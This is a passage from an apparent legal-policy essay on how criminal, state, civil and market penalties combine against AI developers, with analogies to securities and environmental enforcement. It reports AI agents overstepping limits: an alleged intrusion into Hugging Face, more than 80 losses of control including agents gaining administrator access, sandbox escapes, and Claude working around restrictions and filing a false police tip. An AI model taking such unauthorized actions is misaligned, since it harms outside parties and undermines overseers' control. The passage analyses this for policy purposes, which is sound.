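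In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made hacking charges harder in another way. It held that when Perplexity's customers used an AI shopping agent on Amazon's website, the customers, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court also urged caution about stretching what is mainly a criminal anti-hacking law to new technologies (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

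This protects developers whose customers direct the agents, but it may not help a developer in an internal test, where the company itself gave the agents their task. Prosecutors could argue that, under the court's reasoning, OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face. They would still have to show that it did so intentionally.

Some lawyers would prefer a new offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether British law, whose hacking statute dates from 1990, should punish the negligent or reckless release of a system that can do serious damage online. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines five ways an AI agent could commit or organise a crime and asks whether the user, the developer, the agent or any humans it hired would be guilty. The party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations of scenario and party. It is not liable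 at all in nine, though several of these involve the agent itself, which courts could not convict. Krook finds that developers usually lack intent and proposes strict liability offences for those whose systems cause public harm.

### Criminal inquiries so far

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI is the most advanced one announced by an American prosecutor. It began on 21 April 2026, before the state's civil suit, and concerns the shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier, the attorney general, alleges that ChatGPT gave the suspect advice on weapons, timing and location, and is considering charges against the company. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that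 it wants documents including the names of OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting. Those names would help prosecutors work out who was responsible for what.

"If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in the announcement, which the Alachua Chronicle published. Because ChatGPT is not a person, he has to show that OpenAI or one of its employees intentionally helped the gunman. American law generally requires an accomplice to intend to help, and a company's knowledge that criminals use its product is not enough.

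Two earlier prosecutions suggest where criminal liability begins. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on what to write. Two pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. A chatbot that answers a gunman as it would answer anyone seems closer to the FedEx case, so Florida would need evidence that OpenAI acted more like Backpage.

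Uthmeier may see the difficulty. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that in September he said he would push for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. At the end of that month, he was still investigating possible charges.

Less is public about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, and the FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Alabama's subpoena rests on consumer-protection law. Delaware's Department of Justice, which handles both civil and criminal cases, also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). No American prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier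 developer, or anyone who runs one, over something its model did.

### Would the threat of prison drive careful people away?

Someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or a test is safe enough to run. If a wrong decision could mean prison, careful people may refuse the job, since they are the most likely to worry about that risk. Less careful people would replace them.

Higher pay could solve part of this problem. If a careful safety lead had a 1% chance each year of a mistaken conviction, and would pay $4m to avoid one, the company would need to offer an extra $40,000 a year. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might not, and some people would not accept the risk at any salary. The objection is a plausible prediction, but nobody has measured how many safety staff would leave.

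Lando's work on Danish business crime suggests that vague offences can deter useful conduct. A bank's board might drop a sensible plan to buy back the bank's shares because inside information that arrived later could make the purchase look like a crime. Lando also calculates how much wrongful punishment longer sentences would add. If courts convict 100 people a year and are on average 90% sure of their guilt, each extra year on the sentence means ten more years in prison for innocent people. A crime of "recklessly deploying" an AI model would have these problems for as long as experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate. Krook's strict liability offences could be worse, because even the most careful developer could be prosecuted.

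Narrow offences largely avoid the difficulty. A safety lead may not know whether a court will think a test was well designed, but does know whether the results sent to a regulator are real. Crimes such as faking test results or lying to investigators therefore pose little threat to careful people. They also remove the problem of the agent's state of mind, because a human tells the lie. American workplace-safety law takes roughly this approach. Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar note that a breach becomes a crime there only if somebody dies or the firm interferes with inspections, for example by filing false reports.

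Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency, but SB 53 imposes only civil penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk. Making it a crime under that statute to lie to California's regulators would be a modest change. It would not cover a developer that truthfully describes a reckless test and then runs it, so civil penalties and damages would still have to deter such tests.

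## Do stacked penalties discourage developers from finding and reporting failures?

A developer that keeps few records of what its agents do during tests has few failures to report, so it can tell regulators little without lying. Plaintiffs also have little to find. The law professor Jennifer Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that heavy penalties on companies can encourage this kind of ignorance.

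### How a larger penalty can reduce monitoring

A company is generally liable for its employees' crimes, however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring employees can therefore lower its expected penalties by deterring some misconduct, but also raise them by producing evidence of the misconduct that still occurs. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but they also help the government prove whatever fraud remains.

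The threat of prosecution doesn't deter AI agents as it can deter employees, but monitoring agents shows engineers how they escape, so the arithmetic is similar. In an invented example, a developer's agents escape from their test environment ten times a year and do $5m of harm each time. Without close monitoring, the authorities can prove the developer's responsibility only 20% of the time. Monitoring would cost $1m a year and cut the escapes to six. It would also create logs, and some employees would know what was in them, so the authorities would succeed 50% of the time.

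Let S be the total penalty for each proven escape. Without monitoring, the developer has 10 escapes, each with a 20% chance of being proven, so it expects to pay 2S. With monitoring, it has 6 escapes, each with a 50% chance of being proven, so it expects to pay 3S plus the $1m cost of monitoring.

| Total penalty per proven escape | Expected bill without monitoring | Expected bill with monitoring |
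|---|---|---|
| $10m | $20m | $31m |
| $25m | $50m | $76m |
| $50m | $100m | $151m |

Monitoring would cost $1m and prevent $20m of harm to other people. The developer is still better off not monitoring, whatever the penalty, and that advantage grows as more liability regimes add to the total penalty.

Whether stacked penalties discourage monitoring depends on how well monitoring works. If it cut the escapes to three, the expected penalties would be 1.5S, and higher penalties would encourage monitoring. Above four escapes, they would discourage it. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether their monitoring works well enough for higher penalties to encourage it.

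Even when monitoring pays for itself, the developer's incentive to monitor is too weak. With three escapes and a penalty of $10m (the $5m harm from an escape divided by the 50% chance of paying), monitoring saves the developer $5m in penalties but prevents $35m of harm. A $70m penalty would make the saving equal the harm prevented. But each remaining escape would then cost the developer $35m on average for $5m of harm, and the developer would drop useful tests.

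Arlen and Kraakman find that heavy penalties do not discourage precautions that leave the chance of getting caught unchanged. A stronger sandbox prevents escapes without producing evidence about them, so a penalty matched to the harm gives the right incentive to build one. A developer facing heavy penalties may therefore spend a lot on containment and very little on monitoring that could produce evidence against it.

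### A high penalty with large reductions

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default penalty, with large reductions for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. The reduced penalty should stay above zero, because otherwise the company would ignore the harm that remains and do too much of the activity that causes it.

In the example with six escapes, the default could be $25m, which is the $5m harm divided by the 20% chance that a developer pays if it doesn't monitor. A developer that monitors and reports every escape would pay $5m each time.

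| What the developer does | Escapes | Chance of paying | Penalty | Total bill, with monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 10 | 20% | $25m | $50m |
| Monitors but hides what it finds | 6 | 50% | $25m | $76m |
| Monitors and reports | 6 | 100% | $5m | $31m |

The developer now gains $19m by monitoring and reporting, exactly as much as society gains. Arlen and Kraakman would often add intermediate penalty reductions, so that a company that doubts it will get credit for reporting still has a reason to monitor. Oded's *Inducing Corporate Compliance* (2010) ties the reduction to the money the government saves by not having to investigate, which makes it easier to defend in public because it is not simply leniency.

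The federal sentencing guidelines for companies, adopted in 1991, have roughly this structure, but their fine reductions are often too small to encourage reporting. Arlen and Kraakman calculate that a large company may cut its fine by only half if it reports a crime and cooperates. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the government would have caught the company at least half the time anyway. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, notes that crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This fits her view that the guidelines did little to improve detection, although the duration of crimes is a rather indirect measure.

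### When only one enforcer offers the reduction

So far the $25m has been a single sum. Suppose instead that it consists of five sanctions of $5m each, from a federal prosecutor, three state attorneys general and a group of private plaintiffs. Once the developer reports an escape to any of them, all five can use the report to win their cases.

| How many of the five waive their claims | Cost of each reported escape | Total bill for monitoring and reporting |
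|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $151m |
| One | $20m | $121m |
| Three | $10m | $61m |
| Four | $5m | $31m |

Not monitoring still costs the developer $50m. If the prosecutor waives its entire penalty but no one else waives theirs, monitoring and reporting costs more than twice as much.

When three of the five waive their claims, a developer that already knows about an escape is better off reporting it, because reporting costs $10m and hiding it costs $12.5m on average (half of $25m). But the developer would still do better not to monitor at all. A discount that is large enough to make companies report the failures they already know about can therefore be too small to make them look for more.

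The example assumes the worst case, in which every enforcer wins once it has the report, though a real report might help some of them very little. But the example also leaves out lost business, which, unlike a fine, is not reduced in return for reporting. Arlen and Kraakman want judges to count civil, administrative and market penalties together when they set a criminal fine, which the sentencing guidelines let them do only to a limited extent.

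### Do companies respond to offers of leniency?

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that meets all the conditions pays no penalty based on the seriousness of the violation, though it usually has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. It must report within 21 days of discovering the violation. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm.

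In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared facilities that reported violations under the policy with others. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same researchers followed facilities after they reported. Regulators shifted inspections away from them, and their compliance and environmental performance improved.

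These results suggest that leniency works best alongside a real threat of inspection. They don't establish that the policy caused the improvement, because companies chose whether to report, and those that did may already have been trying harder. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico also found, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the EPA found on its own.

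Federal prosecutors make a similar offer. In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offences. If a company voluntarily reports a crime, cooperates and fixes the problem, prosecutors will decline to charge it unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up any profit from the crime. A company that narrowly fails to qualify can get 50% to 75% off the bottom of the fine range (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, *The Disclosure Calculus*, 2026).

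Several companies have already benefited. Bosch was the first, after it agreed to pay $36m to settle allegations about exports to Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reports that an optometry business followed. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes how Extreme Networks paid about $976,000 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. The company did not receive a full waiver because it came forward when press coverage was imminent.

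These cases do not show how many companies found a crime and kept quiet. A JD Supra commentary on the 2023 version of the policy pointed out that the department had published no figures on investigations that began with a voluntary disclosure. Andrews and colleagues say that some companies stay silent because prosecutors may never find out, and because a company that cooperates after getting caught can still earn a substantial reduction in its penalty. They also list private lawsuits among the disadvantages of coming forward.

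The policy would do little for an AI developer. It waives criminal charges, which prosecutors would already struggle to prove against a developer whose agents escaped, but leaves state penalties and damages in place. A report made only to a state or a civil regulator generally does not qualify, and neither does one made after the government has begun investigating. OpenAI might have been too late to qualify, because Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before OpenAI knew about the attack.

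Enforcers can jointly offer lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. In October the Justice Department and the federal health department started a joint pilot for health-care companies that report their own false claims for government money. These companies may pay less than half the usual penalties, according to *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026). But both departments belong to the same government, and persuading fifty state attorneys general to make a joint offer would be much harder.

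### What AI developers have to report, and what they have disclosed

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit starting in January. In the EU, the AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay.

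These duties mostly begin after someone has suffered serious harm, so they miss many of the failures that would be most useful to learn from.

SB 53 also gives developers a weak reason to report the rest. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not stop the attorney general from suing over what they contain. If reporting would raise a developer's expected losses from lawsuits by more than the $1m maximum penalty for failing to report, the penalty alone is not enough to make reporting worthwhile.

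Some developers have disclosed more than the law seems to require. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

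The disclosure brought criticism as well as credit. In one case, a Claude model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

Arlen's model would not predict Anthropic's candour, but Short and Toffel's findings might. By October, several attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and developers had good reason to expect that someone would trace other incidents. Anthropic also sells itself partly on safety, so it may gain more than its rivals from a reputation for openness.

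OpenAI's dealings with California fit Arlen's argument better. The company admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and the state put the admission on the third page of its complaint. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering one of the alleged attacks, which gave OpenAI's agents administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

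Whatever OpenAI tells California may also help the ten other states that are suing it, so its lawyers have a strong reason to say little. They might also want to protect trade secrets or avoid publicising security flaws. OpenAI may dispute California's account of its answers.

### Should reports and near misses bring immunity?

The case for immunity is strongest for near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't. There is usually no victim to compensate and little chance that the authorities would have found out. Other developers can also learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. If a $1m penalty has a 5% chance of applying, waiving it gives up only $50,000 of deterrence. If one report in fifty prevented a $5m accident at another company, each report would be worth $100,000 on average. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often such reports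 would prevent accidents in AI.

Aviation has a scheme of this kind. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use the reports for enforcement, and it waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the person reported promptly. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Immunity could shield negligence. A developer could run a reckless test, report the escape, owe nothing and repeat the test the following week. The EPA's policy addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to correct violations and excluding repeated ones. With a similar exclusion, immunity would have covered few of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control if many had the same cause.

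By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had adopted a narrower protection, making companies' environmental audit reports privileged, which generally kept them out of court. Arlen and Kraakman criticise these laws because a privilege can also protect the employees who did wrong, and because the government has to pay to rediscover what the company already knows. The government then catches fewer violations, so the penalty for each has to be larger to deter equally well. Their first objection is weaker for AI escapes, where there may be no guilty employee to protect, but rediscovery could be very expensive. A privilege that covered a developer's logs as well as its report would leave victims with almost no way to prove a claim.

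Congress defined the protection more carefully in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Federal, state and local governments may not regulate or penalise a company using information they obtained solely through its report, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. Plaintiffs can still seek the underlying records. A similar federal rule for AI incidents would bind all fifty states, which California could not do alone. Plaintiffs could still use a negligent developer's logs to sue it, so the developer would have some reason not to keep them unless the law also required logging.

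## What does the record of securities enforcement show?

For decades, several bodies have been able to pursue an American public company over the same misleading statement. Researchers have measured how often they do so and what it costs the company. No comparable record exists yet for AI developers.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek civil penalties and make wrongdoers hand over their gains. The Justice Department can prosecute, and state officials can sue under state law. Investors can bring a class action, in which lawyers represent everyone who bought shares at an inflated price and are paid a portion of what they recover. Since 1995, investors alleging fraud have generally had to present strong evidence of intent before they can demand the company's documents, so facts from an SEC investigation are very useful to them.

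The SEC fined the sportswear company Under Armour $9m for misleading investors about its sales growth, without alleging fraud. News of the SEC's investigation helped shareholders revive a suit that a court had dismissed, and they won a $434m settlement, according to The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps*. The SEC's fine was about 2% of the combined amount.

*Gatekeeping in the Dark* (Platt, 2019) reports that the SEC denies systematically considering the private suits its cases prompt. Platt's later summary, *The SEC and “Piggyback” Securities Litigation* (2020), proposes that the agency consider these suits when deciding which facts to put in a complaint and whether to demand an admission.

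### Would a single enforcer be better?

Amanda Rose, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, doubts that all these enforcers are worth having. In *The Multienforcer Approach to Securities Fraud Deterrence* (2010), she starts from the burden that enforcement places on honest companies. If they fear that a court will mistake an innocent statement for fraud, they may withhold useful information or overwhelm investors with trivia.

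A federal agency that cared only about the public interest would weigh this cost before suing, and extra enforcers would simply get in its way. Real agencies fall short of that, so extra enforcers might help, but Rose argues that they do so only if three things are true:

- A federal agency acting alone would consistently deter too little.
- The extra enforcers do more good by correcting this than they cost, including the cost to honest companies.
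- No reform of the federal agency would work better still.

Rose thinks it is far from clear that all three hold in the United States. She suggests giving one federal agency exclusive authority over national securities fraud, with reforms to improve its incentives. States and private lawyers might keep a subordinate role.

Class actions have trouble meeting the condition about costs because a lawyer files whenever the expected fee exceeds the lawyer's cost of bringing the case. Suppose the fee is 20% of any settlement and a case costs $1m to bring. A case with a 15% chance of a $50m settlement has an expected fee of $1.5m, so the lawyer files it, even if defending it will cost an innocent company $5m. A case sure to win $3m would bring a fee of only $600,000, so nobody files it. Lawyers therefore sue where losses are large, whether or not other enforcers already cover those cases.

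In *Designing an Efficient Securities-Fraud Deterrence Regime* (2017), Rose points out that a state may do too little to deter a national fraud because it gets only part of the benefit, or too much because it can raise revenue from penalties without suffering all the harm of frightening honest companies. She says that some states have sued companies that had already settled with federal authorities, and that these suits brought in money but deterred little. The claim about deterrence seems too strong, since companies that expect such suits will take them into account. A better objection to these suits is that the states have no reason to ask whether the company has already paid enough.

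### The case for redundancy

Clopton (2016), in *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, defends overlapping enforcement by analogy to engineering, where a spare part can keep a machine running after another part fails. A second enforcer can help if the first makes mistakes, has too little money, lacks information or has conflicts of interest. This works only if the enforcers are different enough that the same problem doesn't disable both.

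Suppose 50 companies out of 1,000 commit fraud. An enforcer that catches 40% of the frauds and wrongly pursues 2% of the honest companies will catch 20 frauds and pursue 19 honest companies. If a second enforcer has the same rates but makes its mistakes independently, the two together will catch 32 frauds and pursue about 38 honest companies. The second enforcer is worthwhile if the good from catching a fraud is at least about one and a half times the harm from pursuing an honest company. But if both enforcers miss the same frauds, the second one catches nothing new.

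Clopton's advice depends on how enforcement is failing. If an enforcer is missing good cases, it helps to let someone else bring them, though letting both sue over the same conduct may undo some of the gain. If an enforcer settles for too little, a further suit can make up the difference, but the new damages should be reduced by what the company has already paid. That reduction would remove much of the stacking that worries Rose, but it would not stop class-action lawyers from bringing weak cases.

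To choose between Rose's and Clopton's views, we would want to know how many sound cases only the extra enforcers bring, how many honest companies they pursue, and whether fraud increases when one enforcer pulls back. But most cases settle, so nobody finds out for certain whether there was fraud. Rose doubts that more research will resolve the question.

### How much do the enforcers overlap?

Cox and Thomas (2003), in *SEC Enforcement Heuristics*, examined 248 class actions that settled between 1990 and 2001. The SEC had also acted in only 37 of them, about 15%.

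| | SEC also acted (37 cases) | Class action alone (211 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Median settlement | $7.2m | $4.8m |
| Median time to settle | 16.6 months | 23.8 months |
| Median market value of the company | $75.7m | $128.4m |
| Settled for under 2% of investors' estimated losses | 0 | 33 |
| Settled for 20% or more of those losses | 9 | 25 |

(The figures for time and market value cover fewer cases, because some data were missing.)

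The 33 tiny settlements look like the nuisance suits that Rose would expect, which companies pay a little to get rid of. The 25 large ones look more like real frauds that the SEC missed, as Clopton would expect. The sample leaves out every suit that a judge dismissed, which makes class actions look better than they are.

Even the tiny settlements are hard to interpret. The companies involved had a median market value of $829m, compared with $102m in the other class actions that proceeded alone. The settlements were also not reliably smaller in dollars. Cox and Thomas suspect that the size of a company's insurance policy determines what it pays. If so, the payment depends only loosely on the harm, whatever the merits of the case.

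The SEC and private lawyers also chose different targets. The SEC favoured small companies, and the only factor that clearly predicted its involvement was whether the company was in financial trouble. The size of investors' losses relative to the company's value did not clearly predict it. Cox and Thomas worry that the SEC may have preferred weak opponents. That would be a poor way to choose cases, but it would also mean that class actions were covering larger companies that the SEC tended to pass over.

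Most class actions involve no SEC case, but the overlap looks much greater if one starts from the SEC's cases. Cox and Thomas also looked at 60 companies that the SEC had investigated for fraud between 1997 and 2002, and found that 33 of them (55%) had faced a private suit. Stacking therefore matters for the companies that the SEC pursues.

Rose and LeBlanc (2013), in *Policing Public Companies*, studied the states' role. They read the annual reports of 1,977 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange for the fiscal years 2004 to 2006. About 27% of the companies disclosed some kind of securities litigation. Well over half of those faced at least two kinds, such as an SEC case and a class action, and nearly 30% faced three or more. (Some of these may have concerned separate events.)

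Of the state cases, 91% had a related federal case or investigation and 67% had related private litigation, so the states rarely found a fraud at a large company that nobody else was pursuing. The 34% of states that elect their securities regulator brought 80% of the cases. They acted at more than four times the rate of other states, after allowing for other differences. Elected officials may care more about victims or more about headlines, but the data don't show which. The period was unusual, because 85% of the state cases came from scandals in the financial industry.

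Jennings's *State Securities Enforcement* (2021) finds that state regulators bring more than twice as many actions as the SEC each year, mostly against local frauds with small losses that federal authorities and private lawyers ignore. Clopton's argument works well for those cases and less well for the large-company cases that Rose and LeBlanc studied.

### What happens when the SEC pulls back?

The SEC has recently cut its caseload, which is a partial test of whether one federal enforcer would be enough. It brought 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025, which ended that September (Carmy-Wiechman and Patti 2025, *SEED Findings on the SEC Enforcement Actions against Public Companies*). This was 30% fewer than the year before, and NYU Stern notes that 52 of the 56 came before the change of administration in January. In the first half of fiscal 2026 the SEC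 brought only five, the fewest in any first half in at least 16 years (Cornerstone Research, *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*).

The SEC brought 348 actions against defendants of all kinds in fiscal 2026 (EconoTimes, *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief*, 2026). That was 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*.

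SEC officials say they care more about the quality of cases than the number. Outgoing officials tend to rush to bring cases before they leave, which exaggerates the drop in cases. Still, if the SEC had exclusive authority, as Rose suggests, a change of president could have removed most of the deterrence for public companies within months. Rose could argue for reforming the SEC's incentives, but nobody has shown how to protect an agency's enforcement from elections.

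Other enforcers have remained active. Park (2024) notes in *The SEC as an Entrepreneurial Enforcer* that private plaintiffs typically file well over a hundred federal securities class actions a year. Oregon sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in April 2025, two months after the SEC dropped its own case. In *Complex and Divided Securities Enforcement Falling to States* (2025), Bloomberg Government expected other states to fill gaps too. It is too early to know whether companies are committing more fraud.

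Park also questions how different the SEC is from private lawyers. He argues that the agency has started to test the limits of the law, partly because large penalties make it look effective. If he is right, replacing class actions with SEC enforcement would bring less restraint than Rose hopes.

### Reputation costs more than the law

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that federal authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Fines and settlements averaged $23.5m per company. Share prices fell by far more than these payments could explain.

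The researchers added up the abnormal falls in each company's share price on the days when news of its case came out. They then subtracted the part that removed the false inflation and the part that reflected expected legal penalties. They treat the rest as lost reputation, meaning that customers, lenders and suppliers will offer the company worse terms. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputational loss was therefore more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

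This method counts any unexplained loss as reputational, including losses caused by news that the managers were less competent than investors had thought. But it also misses some of the worst losses, because many companies were delisted during their cases.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured reputational losses more cleanly in Britain, where between 2001 and early 2011 regulators announced each case only once, at the end, along with the fine, and shareholder suits were almost unknown. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the company had harmed its customers or investors. The share price did not react when the company had harmed people it did not trade with, for example by failing to prevent money laundering.

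This makes sense because a customer who learns that a bank cheats its customers has a reason to leave, while one who learns that it harmed strangers may disapprove but is in no more danger than before. In a later VoxEU column, the same researchers conclude that regulators should set much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

### Shareholders who pay themselves

Securities class actions have a problem called circularity. When a company pays a settlement to investors, its shareholders bear the expense, and many of them are also the investors who receive the money.

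Suppose a company settles a securities class action for $100m and the lawyers take $20m. If the company's current shareholders are roughly the same people who bought at the inflated price, they pay $100m to receive $80m. Insurance does not solve this, because companies buy it with their shareholders' money. Large funds are about as likely to have sold shares at an inflated price as to have bought them, so their gains and losses from fraud tend to even out over the years. *Reforming Securities Litigation Reform* (Rose, 2008) describes an academic consensus that the typical class action cannot be justified as compensation.

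A settlement could still deter fraud, but the managers who lied rarely pay any of the money. Rose argues that big institutional investors already want to prevent fraud because they are among its main victims. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, compared fining them to punishing burglary victims for taking too little care. Criminal law reaches individuals more often. In the 585 cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged 558 people but only 41 companies.

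Spindler (2019), in *Optimal Deterrence When Shareholders Desire Fraud*, replies that shareholders sometimes benefit from fraud, for example if they plan to sell before the truth comes out. Penalising the company then gives them a reason to oppose the fraud. The right penalty would be about the same if managers paid it instead, but they often cannot afford it, which favours making the company pay.

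Damages in these cases can also be much larger than the harm to society. If investors buy ten million shares at $5 too much each, they lose $50m, but the people who sold to them gain $50m. Society is harmed because money goes to worse companies and investors become less willing to buy shares. Full damages could therefore make T many times the harm. But 61% of the settlements in Cox and Thomas's sample were for less than a tenth of investors' losses, and nobody knows whether those settlements were above or below the right amount.

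The SEC's own penalties raise the same question of who should get the money. The Treasury kept them until 2002, when Congress created the Fair Funds rule, which lets the SEC add penalties to the money it returns to victims. At first the rule applied only if the same defendant also had to give up gains from the fraud, but Congress dropped that condition in 2010. Most of the money the SEC collected still went to the Treasury, according to Steinway's *SEC Monetary Penalties Speak Very Loudly, But What Do They Say*. In fiscal 2026 the SEC distributed $731m to investors and obtained orders for $1.095bn, including $343m in penalties.

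Fair Funds changes who receives the money but not how much the company pays for a given penalty, so its effect on deterrence is indirect. Cox and Thomas thought it might encourage the SEC to seek larger penalties. Fair Funds also does not solve circularity, since the victims may still own the company that pays them.

### What carries over to AI

The largest difference is that the victims of securities fraud trade with the company, while most of the organisations that OpenAI's agents allegedly entered did not trade with OpenAI. If the British findings apply to AI, a developer that harms strangers will lose little business over it. In the earlier invented example, the total expected sanction exceeded the harm only because of lost business. Nobody has yet claimed compensation from OpenAI for harm to strangers, so the market and the courts may both be putting too little pressure on developers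 to prevent it.

This may understate the reaction to an escaped agent. A company that pays for AI agents could reasonably worry that the same fault will damage its own systems. Harm to strangers would then give customers information about the product, which a bank's money-laundering failures do not.

The suits over ChatGPT's effect on children and other users are closer to the securities cases, because those people are customers. Developers could lose far more from damage to their reputation than from penalties in these suits, and making them also pay for the full harm through several state suits could deter too much. Enforcers therefore should not use one estimate of lost reputation for every kind of AI harm.

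Circularity is mostly irrelevant to harm caused by AI. Few people whose records an agent exposes, or whose relatives die in an attack planned with a chatbot, own a significant part of the developer, so damages move money from its owners to the victims. Because the victims' losses also aren't gains for someone else, the usual objection that class actions fail to compensate anyone is much weaker. That objection would return if shareholders sued a developer for misleading them about safety.

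Class-action lawyers would probably still choose cases by expected fees. Securities cases suit them because they can use share prices to measure everyone's loss at once. Claims that a developer took millions of children's data under the same terms of use would suit them for similar reasons. Cases where an agent does a few thousand dollars of damage to each of several hundred companies, in different ways, are much less attractive, even if the total is large. This is a reason to have a public enforcer for such harms.

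The securities record also suggests how to read the state suits against OpenAI. All eleven states that have sued elect their attorneys general, which recalls Rose and LeBlanc's finding, but this proves little because 43 of the 50 states do so. In Rose and LeBlanc's sample, there was nearly always a federal case for the states to duplicate. Here there is none, and no federal agency has the SEC's kind of authority over AI developers. The states instead duplicate one another. By Clopton's test, the eight that share outside lawyers are close to being one enforcer, so each adds little chance of catching what the others would miss, yet each can still collect its own penalties.

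## What does the record of environmental enforcement show?

Pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the polluter, such as fishermen downstream, so it resembles an AI agent breaking into a stranger's servers more closely than securities fraud does. American environmental law also combines many kinds of sanction, and economists have years of monthly data on how polluters respond to them.

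### The layers of the Clean Water Act

A factory that discharges waste into an American river needs a permit under the Clean Water Act of 1972. The permit limits how much of each pollutant the factory may release. Large factories have to measure their own discharges and report them every month. State agencies do most of the inspecting and punishing, but the EPA can also enforce the permits itself.

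Miller, Powers and colleagues, in *EPA enforcement*, sort the EPA's powers into administrative orders, civil lawsuits and criminal prosecutions. The agency can impose a penalty by administrative order without going to court, but a judge can impose a much larger one in a civil lawsuit. The maximum a judge could impose was $25,000 a day for each violation for many years and, adjusted for inflation, is now more than $60,000. The main criminal penalties, according to a summary by NOAA, the federal agency for oceans and weather, are fines plus up to a year in prison for a negligent violation and up to three years for a knowing one. By contrast, the hacking law that prosecutors might use against an AI developer has no offence of negligent access.

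People affected by the pollution can also sue to enforce a permit, which is called a citizen suit. The judge can impose the same civil penalties, but the money goes to the US Treasury and the plaintiffs recover only their legal costs. Neuman and Knight (2000) explain in *When Are Clean Water Act Citizen Suits Precluded by Government Enforcement Actions* that Congress restricted these suits where a state or the federal government is already taking action.

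Oil spills create further kinds of liability. The company responsible has to clean up the oil and pay a civil penalty that can depend on the number of barrels spilled. Governments can claim natural-resource damages, meaning money to restore wildlife, beaches and other things that no individual owns. Fishermen, hotels and other private victims can sue for their own losses.

Congress coordinated a few of these claims. A judge setting the oil-spill penalty must consider any other penalty for the same incident, and the government cannot also collect the general civil penalty for the same discharge. But no rule requires the judge to subtract what the company has paid to private victims.

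### Exxon Valdez

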